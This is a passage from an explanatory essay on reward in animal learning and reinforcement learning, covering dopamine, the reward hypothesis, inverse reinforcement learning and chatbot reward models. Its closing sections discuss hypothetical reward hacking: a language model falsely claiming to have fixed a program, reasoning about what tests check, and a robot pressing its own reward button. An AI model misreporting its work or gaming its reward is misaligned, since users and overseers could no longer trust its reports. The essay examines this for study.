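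A result about timing gives the backward-looking account stronger support. Prediction-error models usually treat each pairing of cue and reward as one step of learning, so an animal that gets more pairings in an hour should learn more in that hour. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that how much mice learn from each reward is instead proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times as far apart, a mouse learns about ten times as much from each, so it learns about the same amount over the hour. Defenders of prediction error could change how their model handles time, which Schultz and colleagues admitted in 1997 was a guess, but they would have to explain why learning should follow this rule.

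Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe another kind of dopamine signal. It reflects the difference between what an animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation, whether or not the action is rewarded. Such a signal could strengthen a habit through repetition alone, as Thorndike's discarded law of exercise proposed.

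### Can dopamine define reward?

These researchers agree that sugar water is a reward for a thirsty mouse, but they disagree about dopamine. They test whether sugar water is a reward by seeing whether the mouse licks for it, and then study what dopamine does when the sugar water arrives. If "reward" meant whatever dopamine signals, Jeong and Schultz would have nothing to disagree about.

Meehl's objection therefore still holds against a physiological definition, but it does not rule out using physiology as evidence. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, cites experiments in which monkeys and rodents repeat whatever excites their dopamine neurons. An experimenter could give an untrained rat a new flavour until it is familiar, then record how those neurons respond when the flavour arrives without warning. A strong response would be a reason to predict that the rat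 will press a lever for the flavour, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong. Similarly, people first checked thermometers against what felt hot and cold, and could then use them to measure the temperature of things nobody had touched.

But neuroscientists do not yet trust dopamine over behaviour in the way that physicists eventually came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch. If a flavour excited dopamine neurons but no rat would work for it, neuroscientists would probably decide that the neurons had responded to something other than reward. Greenstreet and colleagues made a similar decision when they called their action signal "value-free" instead of concluding that the actions were rewards.

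## Can every goal be written as a reward?

Samuel wanted his checkers program to win, and a win is easy to turn into a number. It is less obvious how to do this for a goal such as treating two children fairly or never eating the same lunch two days running. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that if this were right, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, then anyone who built an agent that could maximise any reward would have built AI.

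In *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed that intelligence and all the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving to maximise reward. This goes further than Sutton's earlier hypothesis about which goals a reward can express, because it concerns the abilities an agent will develop while pursuing a reward, even a very simple one.

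### Is reward enough for intelligence?

To stay fed, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. Researchers usually study perception, memory and social intelligence as separate problems, but Silver and colleagues think one goal could explain all three. They also think the choice of goal hardly matters. An agent that got a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help it and eventually set up a company to collect pebbles.

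Part of Silver and colleagues' argument is true by definition. They call an agent good if it collects a lot of reward, and argue that a good agent must have whatever abilities its environment demands. But if an environment "demands" an ability only when no agent can do well without it, then every good agent must have it.

The claim becomes informative when someone names the ability in advance. Silver and colleagues do this for a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which they say would presumably need social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replied that the robot might get rid of the children instead, in which case cleanliness would not require that kind of social intelligence. The designer could add penalties for harming anyone, but Glukhov objects that a person then has to supply the knowledge of what the robot must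 not do, and has to add to it whenever the household changes, for example when the family gets a parakeet.

The other part is a conjecture about learning, and it could be false. Silver and colleagues expect that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become intelligent. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose only reward in Go was 1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. It discovered new openings, although nobody had given it that goal. But they acknowledge that Go is a much simpler environment than a squirrel's. The language models that companies now train with rewards are also weak evidence, because they first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, so their abilities don't come from reward alone.

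TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says its supporters mostly show that known solutions are consistent with it. This criticism is fair for the squirrel example, since nobody has measured the squirrel's reward, but less fair for AlphaZero, whose designers chose its reward before it played a game.

### A return to behaviourism?

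Glukhov also argues that the hypothesis is a "reincarnation of radical behaviourism", Skinner's version of behaviourism, with states in place of stimuli, actions in place of responses, and rewards in place of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had tried to answer this charge in advance. They traced the idea that language serves reward back to Skinner, but wrote that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because it allows an agent to build and use internal state, such as a memory of where the nuts are.

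Glukhov answers that Skinner never denied that animals have internal states. Skinner wrote that an organism "behaves as it does because of its current structure", but he thought psychologists would have to make do with its genes and history for the time being. This is accurate about Skinner, but his explanations still made no use of an internal map like the one an agent can have of a maze. An agent with such a map can plan a route it has never taken, and a programmer can inspect the map to see why the agent chose that route.

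However, the reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't use it either. Silver and colleagues say that they do not go into the nature of the agent, and they explain the squirrel's memory by its reward and its surroundings, much as Skinner would have. Their account of language therefore has a gap that Chomsky found in Skinner's. People may talk because talking helps them find food and avoid danger, but this doesn't explain why they say one sentence rather than another.

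Some reinforcement learning researchers accept part of the criticism. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. They call this emphasis on environments "behaviourist" and want to balance it with more work on agents.

### Five conditions on a goal

Sutton's original hypothesis is easier to test once "well thought of" is defined. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a record of everything the agent observes and does. Since an agent can rarely be sure what will happen, the preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks every pair of policies in the same order as the preferences do.

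They focus mainly on Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience, so the same action in the same situation always earns the same amount, whatever happened earlier. They prove that a Markov reward matching a set of preferences exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to show when a person's choices maximise expected utility.

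**Completeness** requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. A judge who wants to be both just and merciful may be unable to rank a just sentence against a merciful one, which is different from finding them equal. If they were equal, making one sentence slightly more merciful would make it the better option, but the judge may still be unable to rank them.

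**Transitivity** rules out circular preferences. If curry is better than pasta and pasta is better than soup, curry must be better than soup. An ordinary instruction can break this rule, though Bowling and colleagues write that no coherent goal can. Suppose three flatmates tell a robot always to cook what most of them prefer. One ranks the dishes curry, pasta, soup; another pasta, soup, curry; and the last soup, curry, pasta. Two prefer curry to pasta, two prefer pasta to soup, and two prefer soup to curry. No reward can match these majority preferences, because curry's number would have to be higher than pasta's, pasta's higher than soup's, and soup's higher than curry's.

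**Independence** requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. A goal that limits an average can violate this axiom. Suppose a company sends out many identical delivery robots and wants them to deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking an average of no more than one parcel per robot. Each robot delivers ten parcels and breaks two if it drives fast, or delivers four and breaks none if it drives slowly.

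If all the robots must do the same thing, the company prefers them to drive slowly, because driving fast breaks too many parcels. But it would rather have each robot toss a coin to choose between fast and slow than have them all drive slowly, because with the coin toss they deliver seven parcels on average and break one.

The company might try a reward of 1 for each delivery and a penalty for each breakage. If the penalty is 3, driving fast scores 10 − 6 = 4, the same as driving slowly. Tossing a coin is then optimal, but so is driving fast every time, which the company has forbidden. With a smaller penalty, only driving fast is optimal, and with a larger one, only driving slowly is. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits can break both independence and the next axiom.

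**Continuity** requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose a taxi must never accept any extra risk of killing someone to save time. Let A be arriving safely in 20 minutes, B arriving safely in 30, and C killing a pedestrian. Any gamble that includes a chance of C is worse than B, and without that chance the gamble is just A, which is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B.

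*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies continuity as the axiom that makes a single number sufficient. Without it, a designer can use a list of numbers, with safety first and time as a tie-breaker. Few people want a taxi to work this way. Time would matter only when two routes were exactly equally safe, and the taxi would probably never drive at all, because staying parked is safer than any trip.

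**Temporal γ-indifference**, the axiom that Bowling and colleagues added, concerns what happens when the same first step comes before two different futures. The step may shrink the difference between them by some factor, but it must not change their order. If t is the first step, h is everything after it and u is how good a history is, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the first step, and γ(t) is a discount factor that may depend on that step but not on what follows. Someone who wants a different lunch every day breaks this axiom, because they prefer salad on Tuesday if they had soup on Monday, and soup if they had salad.

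### Two rooms and two buttons

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest goal that breaks the fifth axiom. There are two states with the same two actions, and the goal is to choose a different action in each state. For example, an agent might walk through a left room and then a right room, each with a red button and a blue button. It may press red then blue, or blue then red, but not the same colour twice.

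Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Then red and blue must both be optimal in each room, since one acceptable policy presses red there and the other presses blue. A Markov reward in the right room can't depend on what the agent pressed in the left one, so an agent that has just pressed red loses no reward by pressing red again. The two forbidden policies are therefore optimal as well.

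Some arithmetic shows that the problem extends beyond ties. Let the rewards for red and blue be a and b in the left room, and c and d in the right room.

| Policy | Total reward | Total if a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue (acceptable) | a + d | 2 |
| Blue, red (acceptable) | b + c | 0 |
| Red, red (forbidden) | a + c | 1 |
| Blue, blue (forbidden) | b + d | 1 |

The totals for the acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the forbidden ones. The forbidden policies therefore have the same average score as the acceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. If the designer favours red then blue, as in the last column, that policy scores highest, but the other acceptable policy scores less than either of the forbidden ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor.

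A designer who would be happy with either acceptable policy could pick one and reward it, as in the last column, but this doesn't work if the designer wants to leave the choice open. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, where any direction is acceptable. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

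They also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked which sets a reward could express. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The proportion that a reward could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike. This shows that the two-room example is not a rare exception, but random sets of policies aren't a sample of what people want, so we can't infer much about real goals from the proportions. More practically, they give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does.

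### What memory can and cannot fix

The two-room problem disappears if the state of the right room includes the colour the agent already pressed. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for pressing blue after red or red after blue, and 0 for everything else. Both acceptable policies score 1 and both forbidden ones score 0.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that two other ways of writing goals can also express the two-room ordering: reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, and linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". But the paper also gives an ordering that an ordinary Markov reward can express and linear temporal logic cannot, so a designer who switches languages may become able to express some goals but unable to express others.

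If the reward can depend on the whole history, the fifth axiom is no longer needed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms guarantee a number u for how good each history is, so the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step changes u. These changes add up to u for the whole history. Bowling and colleagues call this a trivial way to satisfy the hypothesis. It may also be useless in practice, since the agent or its designer might have to remember everything that has happened.

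*Subjective functions* (2025) notes that even properties that seem to belong to the agent can be moved into the environment's state. Adding the colour of the first button is a definite change, and anyone can check whether it works, though it may resemble the way Hull's followers could propose a new drive for each awkward reinforcer. More importantly, some goals can't be written as a reward even with unlimited memory. A delivery robot can remember every moment of its own trip and still not know how many parcels the other robots have broken. Similarly, the flatmates' votes form a cycle however much the cook remembers.

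Whether a goal that involves risk can be written as a reward sometimes depends on the agent's memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. Its goal is a high total, with a penalty for variation in the total. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if it remembers its first result, and a designer can then reward it for doing so.

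Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that Markov rewards cannot express most multi-objective goals, most risk-sensitive goals, or most "modal" goals. A modal goal concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as that a robot should always be able to get back to its charger, even if it never goes there. A reward can represent risk-averse utilities and weighted combinations of objectives, as Silver and colleagues had written, but a weighted combination sets a fixed rate of exchange between the objectives, and many multi-objective goals have no such rate.

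One answer is to use several rewards. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a direct response to Silver and colleagues, argues that an intelligent agent must be able to weigh conflicting objectives, and that a powerful AI with a single reward would be more likely to do harm. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a set of rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random. For instance, the designer in the two-room example could count red presses and blue presses separately and require at least one of each. But when an agent cannot meet all its requirements at once, someone still has to decide which matters most.

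### Goods that cannot be compared

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan are most concerned about completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A reward function has to give every experience a number, so a designer who writes one has assumed that all goods can be compared.

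Choosing between two options doesn't require ranking them, although a defender of rewards could argue that an agent has to do something and that whatever it does amounts to a comparison. Someone who can't compare a walk with breakfast may pick the walk today and breakfast tomorrow without making a mistake either time. If a designer gives the walk a reward of 3 and breakfast a reward of 2, the agent has a reason to skip breakfast whenever it can walk instead, and to give up four breakfasts for three walks, though the designer may never have believed that either trade was right. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would still use rewards, but they want researchers to know which axioms they are imposing on a goal and to be open to other ways of describing it.

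Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, do not dispute the theorem, but argue from biology that living things break two of its axioms. Completeness fails, they say, because evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and nothing makes one better than the other. Neither is better, but this hardly shows that any goal breaks the axiom. Neither evolution nor the grass prefers one outcome to another, so there may be no goal here.

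Their argument about independence is stronger. To survive, an animal has to keep its temperature, acidity and much else within limits. Hamidi and Deacon compare this to gathering food while keeping risk within a budget, a goal that violates independence just as the limit on broken parcels does. The comparison works only if the limit applies to an average or a probability. If an animal dies when it gets too hot, a reward that stops at death can capture that. A squirrel that maximises its chance of surviving the winter is maximising an expected reward of 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, so its goal satisfies independence.

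### What kind of claim is the reward hypothesis?

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is mathematics, so no experiment can refute it. Sutton's hypothesis, by contrast, is about everything we mean by goals and purposes. If the delivery company's limit and the flatmates' vote count as goals, the hypothesis is false as he stated it.

A defender might answer that preferences which break the axioms aren't really goals, but this turns the hypothesis into a definition of "goal". A designer who wants to know whether a reward can capture some purpose then learns nothing from the hypothesis and has to check each axiom. Bowling and colleagues come close to the defender's answer when they say that no coherent goal can involve a cycle. They also set aside the evidence that people choose irrationally, because their result assumes that goals can be stated rationally.

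Many researchers also treat the hypothesis as a working assumption. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan compare it to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following rules. Researchers seldom test such assumptions, but build on them and see how far they get. This one has worked well so far, since it led to many of the field's best-known algorithms, and one goal that is hard to write as a reward is no reason to give it up. But its success doesn't show that every goal can be written as a reward, because researchers who work with rewards naturally choose problems that rewards can express.

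The claim that reward is enough could also be a definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, treats "optimizing rewards" as one of six candidate definitions and judges them by how exact and useful they are, since a definition can't be true or false in the way a prediction can. Chen prefers a definition based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

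Silver and colleagues intend their conjecture about learning as a prediction, but they don't guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. If an agent failed to become intelligent, they could therefore say that it was not powerful enough or that its world was too simple. To test the conjecture, someone would have to specify in advance the environment, the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the abilities that should appear. For the pebble collector, this would include predicting how many pebbles it will have picked up before it starts asking people for help.

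## Can an agent's reward be read off its behaviour?

Anyone with access to a program can look up the reward its designer wrote. Nobody wrote one for squirrels, commuters or the people whose judgements companies use to train chatbots, so researchers have to infer their rewards from behaviour. If they then use the inferred reward to explain the same behaviour, they risk the mistake that Thorndike's group made with the click.

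Such an explanation can be completely empty. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner with a faulty sensor drives into the same table leg all afternoon. We can say that it gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever its policy does, and 0 for doing anything else. Hitting the table leg then earns 1 every time and nothing could earn more, so the robot is behaving optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this reward as

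R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

Here π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in state s. Since this works for any deterministic policy, saying that an agent maximises some reward does not rule out anything it might do. (The goal with two rooms and two buttons was impossible to write as a reward only because the reward had to make two different policies optimal and exclude two others.)

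A reward of 0 everywhere is even less informative. Every policy then earns the same total, even one that chooses at random, so every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned the inference into a mathematical problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program is given a policy and looks for a reward that the policy maximises. Ng and Russell hoped to use this to find out what animals and other natural systems are maximising, and to teach machines skills by demonstration. For example, a car that has inferred where a driver wants to go can find another route when a road is closed, which it could not do if it had only copied the driver's turns.

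A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it chooses leads to at least as much reward in the long run as any other action:

Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and action a

Q^π(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. The policy is optimal if, in every state, no action has a higher Q^π than the one π chooses. If the environment's dynamics are known, each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a computer can describe all the rewards that satisfy them. There are always infinitely many, including a reward of zero everywhere. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls inferring rewards from behaviour "inherently ill-posed".

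As a rule of thumb for choosing among these rewards, Ng and Russell preferred the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty to keep the rewards small and mostly zero. This usually avoids a reward of zero everywhere, which gives no margin, although a heavy enough penalty makes it the preferred choice again. A reward with a wide margin explains the behaviour neatly, but that doesn't show that the agent has that reward.

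Limiting what a reward can depend on does more to give the claim content. Suppose a tiger paces between the two ends of its cage, although it could stay at either. If the reward depends only on where the tiger is, and one end is better, the tiger should stay there. Pacing can be optimal only if both ends are equally good. Someone could still maintain that the tiger prefers one end by letting the reward depend on how long it has been away from the other. That would be reasonable if it led to a successful prediction, such as that a tiger shut in at one end for an hour will hurry to the other.

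### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

Some ambiguity is harmless. In a task that never ends, doubling all the rewards or adding 5 to each doesn't change which policy is best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in dollars or cents.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

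Ng, Harada and Russell had found a way to prevent this in 1999, in the paper that the slides explain. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If every step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so a cyclist who keeps going back and forth will eventually earn more than 100. Now suppose the bonus is instead the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road and no discounting. The step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained, so the two steps together earn −2, the same as without a bonus.

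The intermediate potentials cancel out on any route, so the bonuses change the total for every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive number, adding such bonuses is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

So a perfect cyclist whose only reward is at the goal rides exactly like one who also gains reward for progress and loses it for going back. Watching them learn might not reveal the difference either. Murphy describes a proof that, for a program that stores a separate value for each state, adding these bonuses is equivalent to starting it with Φ as its value estimates. An observer therefore can't tell whether the program gets a reward for progress or just started out expecting that being closer would be better.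 But someone who only wants to predict the route doesn't need to choose between the two rewards, because they predict the same behaviour on every road.

### Bad planning or different values?

These results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour. They point out that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

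Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and found that it doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- the person maximises immediate reward, and gets 1 for whatever they in fact do;
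- the person minimises immediate reward, and gets −1 for whatever they in fact do;
- the person ignores reward, which is always 0.

Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and every correct explanation has to contain enough information to produce that anyway.

They also argued that a sensible explanation would be more complicated than these. It would have to include the person's biases in detail, such as how far irrelevant digits from a social security number change what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This part is only a conjecture. But another of their arguments doesn't depend on it. If we reverse the sign of a sensible reward and replace the planner with one that does the opposite, the behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't tell us whether the chess player is trying to win, or wants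 to lose and is perversely working against that wish. (One could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but only by deciding beforehand which explanation is sensible.)

Watching more games wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same moves in every game. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, since a coach is useful only to a player who wants to win. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. For example, we might assume that players who groan after a move regret it.

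Economists have had a similar dispute about revealed preference, Samuelson's idea that what people choose shows what they prefer. Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that this works only if we assume something about why people choose as they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Two suspects who care only about their own sentences might still keep quiet out of a sense of duty, and an economist who looked only at their choices would wrongly conclude that they cared about each other's sentences. An economist can predict tea sales without knowing why people buy tea, but needs to know why to judge whether the tea makes them better off.

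### One reward, many mazes

Researchers usually get round the problem by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but make serious ones less often. With this assumption, or with limits on the reward, some behaviour no longer fits any allowed reward. But researchers still need a reason to believe the assumption. Amin and Singh proposed watching the same agent in several environments and requiring one reward to fit its behaviour in all of them, which can provide evidence about the assumption.

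In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x, choosing one through square y if it can. This behaviour could mean that only x is rewarding, or that y is rewarding too, but less so. When the walls are moved to make a second maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. Its route in a third maze shows that it prefers y to x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

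The trivial reward does badly in this test. If the agent turned right at some square in the first maze, a reward of 1 for turning right there predicts that it will keep trying to do so even when a wall blocks the way. We could write a new trivial reward after seeing what the agent does in the second maze, but it would not have predicted anything. The zero reward passes every test because it allows any behaviour. Amin and Singh set it aside by assuming that the agent cares about something.

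Amin and Singh's test follows the same reasoning as Meehl's defence of reinforcement. If we infer a reward from an agent's behaviour in one maze and use it to predict the agent's route through another, the evidence for the reward doesn't come from the behaviour it explains. The prediction will fail if no single reward fits both mazes.

Amin and Singh tried this in simulated mazes of 100 squares, of which one was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best of many versions of Ng and Russell's method. Amin and Singh's program chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it could. After 25 mazes, its largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

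Their agents were perfectly rational, though, and the rewards depended only on the square. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider rewards that also depend on how an action turns out. Suppose a lever opens a red door half the time and a blue door the other half. An agent that gets 5 for either door will behave like one that gets 10 for red and 0 for blue, since both average 5. If someone changes the lever so that it opens the red door nine times in ten, the first agent still averages 5 but the second averages 9, so they may behave differently. A reward that fits the first environment perfectly can therefore be badly wrong in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen in every situation where the chances have changed, and suggest combining data from several environments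 to reduce the ambiguity.

Testing an agent in more environments doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because a player who wants to lose and works against that wish would pass every test that an ordinary player passes. If a reward and a planner together predict the agent's behaviour, we have reason to believe that the pair describes the agent. But to say which of its actions are mistakes, we still need an assumption about how it plans.

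### Learning a reward from people's comparisons

Companies that train chatbots often infer a reward from people's choices. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a "reward model" to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. A standard assumption is that

P(A chosen over B) = e^(βG_A) / (e^(βG_A) + e^(βG_B))

G_A and G_B are the values of the two answers, and β measures how reliably people pick the better one. When β is 1, A is worth about 1 more than B if people choose A 73% of the time, and about 2 more if they choose A 88% of the time.

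People's mistakes make it possible to infer how much more they value one answer than another. Skalse and colleagues show that if people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal which answers they valued more but not how much more. The inference works only if the mistakes follow the formula. If people in a hurry tended to pick the longer answer without reading either, the reward model would treat length as something they value. It would confuse bad planning with different values, as an observer might with the chess player.

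This does happen. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists a bias towards long answers among the well-known faults of models trained in this way. One could test for this bias by giving people plenty of time, or by showing them pairs of answers of equal length, and checking whether the reward model still predicts their choices. If it didn't, the company would have a reason to doubt that people value length. The chatbot's actual reward would still be the reward model's score, however badly that score represents what people want.

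### What was a language model rewarded for?

Several groups have tried to infer, from a language model's answers, the reward that shaped them. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They inferred a reward by comparing the trained models' answers with those of the original models. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the reward used in training.

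This evidence is weaker than it seems. To infer the reward, Joselowitz and colleagues paired harmless answers from the trained model with toxic answers from the original one. Almost any method that learned to separate these pairs would have learned something about toxicity, so much of the result came from the choice of pairs. And if the inferred reward matches people's labels better than the real reward did, it may be a better detector of toxicity, but it isn't an exact copy of the real one.

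Beigi and colleagues did not sort the answers in this way. They compared a model before and after training, using a formula that follows from a common training objective:

R(x, y) = β log(π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x)) + c(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. This β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its earlier version, and c(x) is an unknown number that is the same for every answer to a question. If training makes one answer three times as likely and leaves the probability of another unchanged, the first answer's reward must be about 1.1 × β higher. Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group of answers by the earlier model, and used the network's scores as the reward instead of calculating the probabilities directly.

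The formula assumes that training found the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the earlier model. Without some check, it has the same fault as the reward for the vacuum cleaner. If someone randomly scrambled part of the model, the formula would still produce a reward for which the scrambled model was the ideal result, even though no reward had caused the change.

Beigi and colleagues could check their reconstructed reward because they knew the real one. The correlation between the two was at least 0.89 in every set-up. This is good evidence that the method works, though at 0.89 about a fifth of the variation in one reward is unrelated to the other. They also trained the earlier model on the reconstructed reward, and the resulting model won about half of its comparisons with the original trained model. This is weaker evidence, because a reward calculated from the difference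 between two models should reproduce that difference. They acknowledge that many rewards could produce the same model, and say they need only one that explains the change faithfully.

Other groups deal with the ambiguity more directly. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates how probable each of a range of objectives is, so an auditor can see how uncertain the answer is. *Learning from Failures* (2025) gives special attention to failures instead of treating all pairs of answers alike, and reports sharper and more stable results. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests checking inferred rewards against models of how people work out each other's goals, under different assumptions about how people think.

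Amin and Singh's test would be harder to pass. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observed that most earlier work inferred a reward from one fixed environment and set out to find rewards that carry over to new tasks. For a language model, researchers could infer a reward from its answers to medical questions, then use it to predict what the model will do when someone asks it to repair a program and the tests keep failing. If the inferred reward favoured admitting uncertainty, the model should report that it couldn't fix the program. If the model pretended to have succeeded, the researchers would have to conclude that this reward doesn't describe it in both settings, however well the reward fitted the medical answers.

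## Does rewarding an AI agent make it want the reward?

Suppose a language model often tells users that it has fixed a program when it hasn't, and such answers earned high rewards in training. The rewards help to explain the behaviour, but they don't show that the model is trying to get reward. Training may just have made these answers more likely, as escaping made Thorndike's cats more likely to claw the loop. A behaviour can persist because it earned reward in the past, even if the agent doesn't now aim to get reward. If the agent does act in order to get reward, it should behave differently once it believes that something else earns the reward.

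Experiments on animals can separate these two claims. Spence and Lippitt's rats had all received the same training, so when the hungry rats and the thirsty rats chose different sides of the maze, the difference must have come from what they needed at the time.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning would not, in general, produce agents that mainly value reward. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which use the reward to change the network so that whatever in it led to a rewarded action becomes more likely to lead to that action again.

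Turner imagined a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the network is recognising rubbish and steering the arm towards it when the reward comes, training strengthens those two processes. It can't strengthen a desire for reward that played no part in the action. The robot may later learn what the button does and could press it itself, but that would train it to press the button, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. If by then it cares about putting rubbish in the bin, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

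Turner disagreed with people who thought that training, by selecting agents that get a lot of reward, presumably selects agents that want it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, Turner argued, yet most people care more about food, friends and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Training also selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a door, and the door is the only red thing in the building, training favours a robot that wants to reach red things as much as one that wants reward.

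This argument doesn't cover every agent. Some programs predict how much reward each plan will bring and choose the one with the highest prediction, so they aim at reward, or at least at their prediction of it. A question on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Language models raise a different problem for Turner. His robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, but a language model has read about rewards, graders and cheating AIs before its reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons that "the tests probably check for this", and the resulting answer earns a high reward, training can strengthen that way of reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point, but he still doubts that ordinary training will produce an agent that cares mainly about the reward signal.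 His argument shows that an agent need not want reward, but we have to test a particular agent to find out whether it does.

### Running past the coin

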